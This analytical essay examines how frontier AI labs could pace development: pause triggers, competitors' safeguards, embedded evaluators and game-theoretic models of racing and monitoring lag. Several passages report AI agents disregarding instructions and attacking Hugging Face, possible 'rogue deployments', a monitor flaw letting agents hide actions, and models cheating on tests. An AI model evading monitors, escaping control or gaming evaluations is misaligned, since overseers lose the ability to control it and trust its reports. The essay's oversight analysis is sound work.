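| Strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make that argument themselves | Match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
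| A competitor at this level is careless | None to delay |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third row is where a leader's decision is hardest, and Anthropic has promised nothing there. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that the company was free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but rivals cannot plan around a pause that Anthropic has only said it would consider.

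The first commitment would rarely apply in a close race. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch's index in late November 2026, so neither could have had clear evidence that the other would not soon match its next model. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as enough evidence and a significant lead, and the wording favours continuing in doubtful cases.

The commitment to pause also ends if a follower narrows the leader's lead enough. Suppose a leader is five months ahead and considers any lead over two months significant. If its follower continues at full speed, the leader may resume after three months, whether or not it has made its model safe.

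### Rivals' safeguards

Anthropic's second commitment can easily stop applying because it requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. One secretive company would be enough to release Anthropic from the obligation to delay. Even if Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of getting that evidence about each of four competitors, its chance of getting it about all four would be only 41 percent.

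Other labs have stated the reverse condition. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

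There is a reasonable argument for letting a lab relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second lab's refusal to provide it prevents less harm. The argument is much weaker for accidents. A rival's failure to contain its agents does not make another lab's agents less dangerous, and two labs with poor containment have more accidents than one. A lab that relaxes a safeguard should therefore have to show that this particular safeguard has become useless, not just that a rival is generally careless.

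OpenAI's most useful protection is its requirement to announce the change, because this gives the accused rival a chance to answer. Without an announcement, a lab could weaken its safeguards in response to a rumour, and its rivals might then react to that change.

### A dangerous capability

A leader could instead act when a model acquires a dangerous ability, whatever its rivals are doing. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy is reached when a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic would then apply its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. Sharing recommendations is an intervention with a trigger, because Anthropic has committed in advance to telling governments what they might do about all developers' models.

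This kind of trigger can come early, since a developer can test a model before releasing it. However, the developer usually chooses and runs the tests, and if it fears the consequences, it has a reason not to test thoroughly. Tests may also underestimate the model's abilities. Even a careful lab may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's earlier thresholds for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

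Outsiders may also interpret a threshold differently from the company that wrote it. Fortune (2026) reported that several independent safety experts thought the attack on Hugging Face might have crossed the threshold for "critical" risk, the highest level in OpenAI's own policies. If only the developer decides whether it has crossed its threshold, it can keep working while others dispute its decision.

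### An incident

One proposed trigger is an accident, which is easier to observe than a capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that every frontier company should behave as if the attack had happened to it, since similar but milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

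The attack did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its instructions might take over the internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the attack was an early warning, because it exposed the fault before the models were capable enough to cause a disaster. That was lucky, because with a stronger model the first visible accident might be the disaster itself.

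The rest of the industry also took a long time to respond to the warning. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, 63 days after the attack began. No lab appears to have said in advance that it would pause after an accident at a rival. If labs had agreed on what counts as a serious incident and what each would do first, they could have started responding in July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed what had happened.

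An incident trigger can discourage honesty if only the lab that reports an accident has to stop. This is less likely if all labs have to stop briefly, because the reporting lab then does not fall behind. However, every lab would also have a reason to hope that the others kept quiet, and a lab about to lose its lead might report something trivial. Independent investigators would need to decide whether an incident counted.

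### The pace of automated research

Many of the 2026 proposals concern AI systems that do AI research. If models speed up the creation of better models, the danger grows and there is less time to intervene. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to control this process but set no threshold for using them. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, so the people who know most about the labs' progress agreed that such tools might be necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented, in a personal capacity, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

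Anthropic had raised the problem in June in *When AI builds itself*, which reported that AI was already speeding up the company's research and might eventually design its own successor, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, a joint pause would require a way to check that rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds for going too fast, and a body with the standing to call the pause. None of these existed at the time. OpenAI responded that the pace should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

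Under its own threshold, Anthropic would consider research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explained much of the doubling.

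"Twice the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 81 times more effective. Doubling the rate of progress would require far more than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort does not usually produce twice the progress.

Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic would not consider it crossed if AI systems only kept progress at a constant rate as other sources of progress ran out, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasons that a steady trend is likely to continue, whereas the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. But a lab could come to depend on AI for most of its progress without ever crossing the threshold.

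Public data are not enough to determine whether the rate has doubled. In the second half of 2026, the top score on Epoch's index rose nearly twice as fast as before, but this isn't Anthropic's measure, and AI was probably already contributing to the earlier rate. Using a different baseline could lead to the opposite conclusion.

A threshold based on speed may also trigger action late. If a lab needs three months of results to confirm that progress has doubled, it will have made six months' worth of ordinary progress by then. Anthropic can act sooner because its definition includes progress that it expects, but then the trigger depends even more on its own judgement.

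### Amodei's speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would admit *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access who would check whether the lab kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress", in some cases with the government's help because competition law might otherwise block an agreement. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent the time making their systems safer.

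The speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the third of Amodei's four levels of international agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei compares this limit with SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. It objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The objection is strong against an agreement between hostile states, but weaker among labs that admit evaluators, who could see what the computers were doing.

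It is also difficult to decide what to limit. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei concedes that a limit on inputs may be "gameable". For example, if a rule capped the computing power a lab could use for automated research, the lab might classify some experiments as product development. A limit on results would be harder to evade in this way, but it would depend on tests, and the lab's models might perform badly or cheat on them.

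In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. The six-week delay was not a response to a security or safety problem.

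The delay therefore differs from the pauses of the summer. Anthropic was setting an example, and Amodei hopes that competitors will copy responsible practices because they want to attract the same staff and customers. But Anthropic did not start the delay in response to a published trigger, and its planned length does not depend on what rivals do. Competitors may learn from it that a lab can withstand a delay, but they would not learn what would lead Anthropic to delay again.

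Anthropic also limited its own speed by introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. If each model takes 12 weeks to develop and must help develop the next, the wait lengthens the cycle to 14 weeks. If each model takes only two weeks, the wait doubles the cycle to four. Even if research became almost instantaneous, the lab could complete only 26 such cycles a year. The rule therefore has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whether progress has doubled. However, the lab can keep using its older models during the wait, so the actual delay will be smaller than these figures suggest.

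Anthropic has not finished its wider plans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company promised in its October roadmap to deliver a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027.

### Who decides that a condition has been met?

In most of these proposals, the lab itself judges whether the trigger has been met. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks why anyone should expect the company to recognise that situation and act on it. Belief is a poor trigger because outsiders cannot observe it and the people concerned have strong reasons not to change their minds. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests conflict, and notes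 that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead on 19 November.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to reduce this dependence on the lab's own judgement. Amodei compares them with supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who reports that a lab has crossed its threshold may embarrass the lab but cannot make it stop. Zvi also found that labs have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

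Written reports can be gamed too, so a trigger based on them depends on the lab's good faith. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report in a way that stops a determined lab from complying while revealing little. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's AI safety law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a lab might write one report for the law and use another in practice. An honest lab might also have good reasons to keep two documents, since a legal definition of risk can differ from its own.

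Other proposals from 2026 would use different judges. Hassabis suggested in July that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown, and Musk suggested peer review of models before release. Reviewers from rival labs would understand the technology well but would profit from delaying a competitor. Two labs that reviewed each other might also agree to be lenient. These conflicts of interest matter less when several reviewers have to publish their reasons.

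The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under an ordinary trigger, a lab continues until someone shows that its model is dangerous, but if a regulator requires a safety case, the lab waits until a reviewer accepts its argument that the model is safe. Uncertainty then leads to delay. The result depends on whether the reviewer is independent and can understand the evidence. Anthropic requires a similar argument of itself when it has a significant lead, but it also judges whether the argument is good enough.

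| Trigger | Who measures it? | How could a lab game it? | Early enough? | What ends the intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival likely to build AGI within two years (OpenAI's Charter) | OpenAI | Deny that the rival is safety-conscious | Usually, if the forecast is good | Not stated |
| Clear lead with a highly capable model (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Decide that the lead is uncertain | Only for a lab far ahead | A strong safety argument, or loss of the significant lead |
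| All close competitors have strong safeguards (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Find one competitor's evidence inadequate | Not if one competitor is careless | Matching the competitors' risk reduction |
| Rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, 2025) | OpenAI | Exaggerate the rival's carelessness | Does not apply, since it loosens safeguards | Not clear |
| AI progress doubles because of automation (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Choose a favourable baseline | Perhaps not, unless it acts on a forecast | A strong safety argument, if Anthropic also has a clear lead |
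| Serious incident at any lab | The lab, victims and investigators | Conceal or reclassify the incident | After the first harm | Usually repairs |
| Legal limit on self-improvement (Amodei) | Evaluators or a regulator | Move research outside the limit | Yes, if the limit applies from the start | A change in the law |
| No accepted safety case | The judge of the case | Write a persuasive but misleading case | Yes, if required before training | Acceptance of the case |

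An incident is the most observable trigger, but it can easily come too late. A safety case requirement can apply early and has a clear end point, but it needs an authority that competing labs would struggle to create. The triggers labs have adopted mostly avoid the need for such an authority by leaving the decision to the labs themselves.

### When each lab reacts to the other

A lab restrains itself least in a close race if it slows down only when it is ahead and relaxes its safeguards when rivals are careless. In the earlier example, the leader resumes after three months because its lead is no longer significant. If the follower has weak safeguards, the leader now also has a reason to loosen its own. The leader has given up three months, and the field is safer only if the leader used that time well.

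The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes a situation they call *Subversion*, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to take advantage. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply falls. A leader that pauses because it is ahead should therefore spend some of the pause showing the laggard the evidence that alarmed it.

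A lead-based rule can fail even when neither lab wants to race. Suppose two labs both have public models that score 174 on Epoch's index and unreleased models that score 177. Each knows its own score but guesses that the other has reached 180, so each believes it is three points behind, or about two and a half months at the usual rate of progress. What happens next depends on which rule they both follow.

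| Shared rule | If each believes it is ahead | If each believes it is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down only with a clear lead | Both slow down | Neither slows down |
| Stop and assist a safety-conscious rival that is closer to success | Neither stops | Each offers to assist the other |
| Slow down above an agreed level of danger if the other lab does too | Both slow down | Both slow down |

If two labs each wrongly believe they are behind, the first rule leaves both racing, although each would slow down if it thought it was winning. Under OpenAI's Charter, the same mistake could lead them to cooperate, provided each considered the other safety-conscious and close enough to success. Their offers to cooperate would at least start a conversation in which they might discover that they were level.

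Better information would not fix the first rule, which applies only to a clear leader. If the labs exchanged their scores, they would learn that neither had a lead, and neither would have to slow down. Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a tie is the position from which joint pacing can last. The rule is therefore useless in the situation where each lab would give up the least under an agreement.

Relaxing safeguards in response to a rival can do more damage. Suppose both labs start with safeguards of strength 100, and each underestimates the other's by 10 percent because it cannot see private precautions. Each tries to stay 5 percent more protective than its rival appears to be. Each sees the other at 90, so both move to 94.5. After ten such adjustments, both are at about 57, and each still believes it is the more careful one. With accurate information, neither could justify the first cut.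 A fixed minimum would stop the decline at that level.

The third rule in the table avoids these failures because it depends on the danger and the other lab's agreement, not on who is ahead. Neither lab has to slow down alone, so a lab loses little if it offers and the other refuses. The rule could also cover the case that Anthropic's commitments leave unresolved, in which a careless competitor is close behind. The leading lab would at least have to propose a joint slowdown before deciding to continue. The labs would still have to agree on how to measure the danger, and each would need a way to check whether the other had slowed down.

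## How much must a leader be able to see?

A lab that promises to slow down if its rival does needs a way to tell whether the rival has slowed. It would want to know how capable the rival's unreleased models are, how much computing power goes into building stronger ones, how much work the rival does on safety, and what has gone wrong at the rival. In late 2026, a leader could see only part of this.

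| What the leader wants to know | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Internal capability | Scores of released models, and figures that labs choose to publish | Unreleased models and training runs in progress |
| Compute use | Announced chip purchases and data centres | How a lab divides its chips between research and customers |
| Safety effort | Published policies, risk reports and outside reviews | Skipped tests, staff time, and how well the safeguards work |
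| Incidents | Those that victims notice or labs disclose | The rest |

Internal capability matters most for an agreement about speed. Labs use their strongest models privately before releasing them, if they release them at all, so public benchmark scores only show a leader where its rivals were some time ago.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has seen an unusually broad range of what labs keep private. For its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI's agents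 attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had started the test itself, so the attack was not quite what METR had described, but the warning was clearly relevant.

The assessment covered February and March, and the public learned the results at least seven weeks later. That delay is more than twice Anthropic's three-week lead over OpenAI in June. A competitor that relied on such reports might be judging its rivals by models they had already replaced.

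Published evidence about safety can be out of date in the same way, and it can also be weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* argues that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey on the use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Both documents covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so neither applied to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

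### How long can a rival race in secret?

The *monitoring lag* is the time it takes a lab's rivals to learn what it has done. Fudenberg and Koh add this lag to their two-firm model of racing and pacing. A firm's new capability stays private for a time L, then becomes public and starts to earn money and add to the risk. Both firms promise to pace at the speed of safety progress, g, and each will race forever once it learns that the other has cheated.

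A firm that races in secret gains 1 − g of capability on its rival in every unit of time. When the rival finds out, the cheat is already L(1 − g) ahead. The rival then races as well, but both have the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. The cheat's payoff is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds.

Here s is the time since the cheat's faster progress became public, and Λ(s) is the hazard accumulated by then. The integral from 0 to L covers the period when the rival's public models still advance at the slower speed, and the integral from L onwards covers the race that follows. Honest pacing is worth P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)), as in the version without a lag. The promise holds only if B(L) is no greater than P.

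With the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5) and a constant hazard λ whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold, P is 0.4 and the formula becomes

B(L) = 1 / (1.5 + λ) − 0.5 e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) / ((1.5 + λ)(2 + λ)).

The longest lag at which pacing survives, L*, is the one that makes B(L) equal to 0.4. It satisfies

e^(−(1.5 + λ)L*) = 0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ).

If the hazard is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.232 and L* is 1.461 / 2.4, or about 0.61. If the hazard is 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.832 and L* is about 0.09.

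| Hazard λ | Longest lag, L* | Cheat's lasting lead | Cheat's extra profit once both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag | – | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 36% |
| 1.0 or above | Pacing can last at any lag | – | – |

One time unit is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh do not convert it into months, and no conversion makes all the example's values realistic. If a unit were a year, a hazard of 0.9 would mean a 59 percent chance of disaster within the year, and a firm would value a dollar of profit a year away at five cents. If a unit were ten years, the same hazard would be about 9 percent a year, but L* would be about six years. The extra profit in the last column is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the unit. At a hazard of 0.6,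 a promise to pace fails if a firm could earn about 5 percent more by cheating in secret than it would in a race between equals.

Labs therefore need the fastest information when the danger is moderate. Lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the tolerable lag by a factor of seven. The lag makes no difference outside the middle range of danger. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so better monitoring makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

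The assumption that a hidden model adds no risk is a serious weakness, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If internal models are dangerous from the start, a lab that cheats bears some of the danger before it earns anything, which should make cheating less tempting. But a disaster could then happen before anyone outside the lab knows it has been cheating.

### Waiting for the other lab to stop

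When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) starts from this exchange and examines what happens when a firm cannot immediately see that its rival has stopped.

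In this model, each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops permanently. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability, because a firm that stops there knows the other will stop too.

Now suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The rival keeps racing until it hears, and meanwhile the firm that stopped loses business and remains exposed to the danger, so each firm would rather the other stopped first. Economists call this a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both sides lose by continuing but each hopes the other will give up sooner.

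In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the hazard during a race is 1 per unit of time, so a disaster takes one unit to arrive on average. Their formulas give the following payoffs per unit of a firm's current profit.

| Average delay of the news | Both stop together | Rival stops first | Firm stops first | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
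| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 1.2 |

If the average delay is longer than 15 units, both firms may race forever, in which case a disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, at least one firm would gain by stopping first, so the race must end. Faster news also shortens the war of attrition, because firms have less to gain from going second. With a delay of 0.1, going second is worth only about 7 percent more than going first.

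A cutoff of 15 allows a very long delay, with the rival hearing of the stop before a disaster only one time in 16. A firm will still take that chance because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the cutoff would fall to 7. As with a rival that races in secret, labs need faster information when the danger is lower.

A lab that pauses training can resume it, as OpenAI did after 11 days in the autumn of 2026. A leader would therefore need continuing access, rather than a single inspection, to confirm that its rival had stopped and had not started again.

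Faster news can even do harm when firms barely trust each other. In a version of the same example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. The firms could then agree to stop together if news took more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it took between 0.6 and 2.3 units, the agreement would collapse, because each firm would do better to wait for proof that the other had stopped. With a delay below 0.6, a firm would gain by stopping first and letting the other respond. However, this harm occurs only when the chance of a rational rival is between about 7 and 12 percent. A leader with more confidence in its rivals than that can treat faster news as an improvement.

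### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached a less favourable conclusion about information in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus safety. They found that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's abilities, and even about their own.

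Suppose two teams each have an ability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each cares only about winning with a safe AI. If neither team knows its own or its rival's ability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both abilities are public, the stronger team can choose a safety level equal to its lead and still win, even if the weaker team abandons safety altogether. The stronger team is therefore more careful when it is far ahead, but both teams take hardly any precautions when they are nearly level. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

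Fudenberg and Koh describe that model as a static race, in which firms cannot coordinate over time. Each team chooses its safety level once. It may learn how capable its rival is, but it cannot see the rival cut its safety work and respond. There is only one prize, so losing narrowly is as bad as losing heavily. In Fudenberg and Koh's own models, both firms keep earning and each can respond to the other, so information about a rival helps enforce restraint.

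The effect of sharing information depends on whether labs have agreed on a limit. If they have, a lab can use a rival's test score to check whether the rival has kept to it, but otherwise the score shows how much safety work the lab would have to drop to win. A leader should therefore try to agree on a limit before or while asking everyone to publish their progress. It could also ask for less, such as an independent statement that each lab is within the limit, which would reveal cheating without telling closely matched labs exactly how close they are. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November and proposed them as a measure for pacing, labs had no agreed limit to compare them with.

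### When is an alarm worth acting on?

A leader that watches its rivals will usually get ambiguous signs, such as an unexpected chip order or a rumour from a former employee. Suppose 5 percent of rivals that have promised to pace are secretly racing, and the leader's monitoring flags 80 percent of them but also 10 percent of the honest rivals. Among 1,000 rivals, it would flag 40 of the 50 that are racing and 95 of the 950 that are honest. About 30 percent of the flagged rivals (40 of 135) would therefore be racing.

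Whether that is good enough depends on how the benefit of intervening against a cheat compares with the harm of intervening against an honest rival. If the benefit is five times the harm, the leader should act whenever the probability of cheating, p, satisfies 5p > 1 − p, which means p is above one sixth, or about 17 percent. This alarm passes that threshold, so the leader should act on it even though it is probably false.

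If honest rivals set off the alarm 30 percent of the time, there are 285 false alarms for every 40 true ones. The alarm is then right only about 12 percent of the time, and the leader should not act on it alone. Acting on the alarm alone breaks even when honest rivals set it off about 21 percent of the time. Even catching all 50 cheats would not solve the problem, because the alarm would still be right only 15 percent of the time. When cheating is rare, a leader gains more from reducing false alarms than from improving detection.

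The threshold also depends on the intervention. Asking an independent evaluator to check does little harm if the check proves needless. If the benefit of catching a cheat this way is 20 times the harm of a needless check, the threshold is below 5 percent, and the leader should ask for checks even without an alarm. If a needless intervention does as much harm as a necessary one does good, which is plausible for abandoning an agreement, the alarm must be right at least half the time.

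The more often a leader checks, the more likely a false alarm becomes. With a 10 percent rate of false alarms and a separate check every month, an honest rival has a 72 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year. If every alarm ended the agreement, honest labs would soon be racing. The leader could wait for a second alarm from an independent source. Two newspaper stories based on the same anonymous employee would not count as independent. If the second source is as accurate as the first, 32 cheats and about 10 honest rivals set off both, so 77 percent of double alarms identify real cheats. But waiting for both alarms misses 18 of the 50 cheats, compared with 10 when the leader acts on one.

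Nobody has measured these rates for AI labs, so a leader that wanted to rely on such signs would have to estimate the rates, preferably before it had a particular rival in mind.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators could provide faster news and fewer false alarms. In September 2026, Amodei promised them employee-like access to Anthropic, with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

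Outside researchers had already used this kind of access to find faults. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

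Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture therefore did not meet the standard a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess.

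METR's later arrangement with Anthropic is much closer to the original promise. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but receive less information than METR.

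OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described their assignments. Apollo is to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

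| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | METR's own assessments, which Anthropic cannot block | Two reports |
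| What the lab may remove | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |
| Explaining the gaps | METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees | Apollo may explain how removals and other limits affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits essential. The right is valuable because readers can then tell a clean result from a question that Apollo could not investigate.

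The OpenAI programme still falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

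OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a pilot, but assessors who need permission to talk to most employees can't see the company as an employee would.

Other limits make the evaluators' reports harder to rely on. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR's assessment is also narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Even generous access would not guarantee a thorough review. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents,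 whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own.

Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees might decide that talking to an evaluator is too risky.

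### What rivals learn from the evaluators

Under these terms, rivals learn what the evaluators publish. CNA reported that labs worry an assessor might also take trade secrets to a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and the timing of publication. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may come to know more than either company about how far apart they are, but it would break its promises if it told one lab the other's secrets.

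This secrecy limits what the evaluators can do for an agreement on pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator who tracks internal research could shorten or eliminate the monitoring lag. That would require the evaluator to tell rivals promptly when a lab speeds up. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, so if rivals had to wait for a report published at the end, they would learn about a change made in the first week almost four months late. The four assessors at OpenAI study alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none is assigned to measure how fast OpenAI is advancing.

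An evaluator could help without revealing a lab's methods or its model's architecture to rivals. It could state each month whether the lab was within an agreed limit and report a serious breach within days, so the monitoring lag would be at most about a month. The labs would first have to agree on the limit and let the evaluator publish these statements without their approval. Evaluators would also have to use the same measure at each lab, since a claim that a lab is "within the limit" means little if the lab wrote the test.

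### Compute records and incident reports

Compute monitoring can give an earlier warning than embedded evaluators' published reports, because a lab needs chips before it has a new model. Chip makers and cloud companies know how much they supply, and outsiders can often see large data centres under construction. But these totals are a poor sign of cheating. In Gan's three-lab model, a lab could raise its capability research from 10 to 50 percent of its computing power without extra chips, by serving fewer customers. And a lab that keeps its promise may still build a data centre to serve more customers.

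A lab's internal records of which jobs run on which chips would be much more informative. An evaluator would still need to check that the lab had labelled its research honestly, and the lab could use chips that do not appear in the records.

Confirmed incident reports, by contrast, are seldom false alarms, because an agent that breaks into another company leaves specific evidence that a lab can hardly explain as ordinary business. But the reports arrive after the harm, and a lab may race for months without an accident. An incident is also better evidence of poor containment than of a broken promise about speed.

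Voluntary reports may miss a lot as well. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Some of those incidents may have been minor, but a leader that counted only the incidents in the news could still badly underestimate how often a rival loses control of its models.

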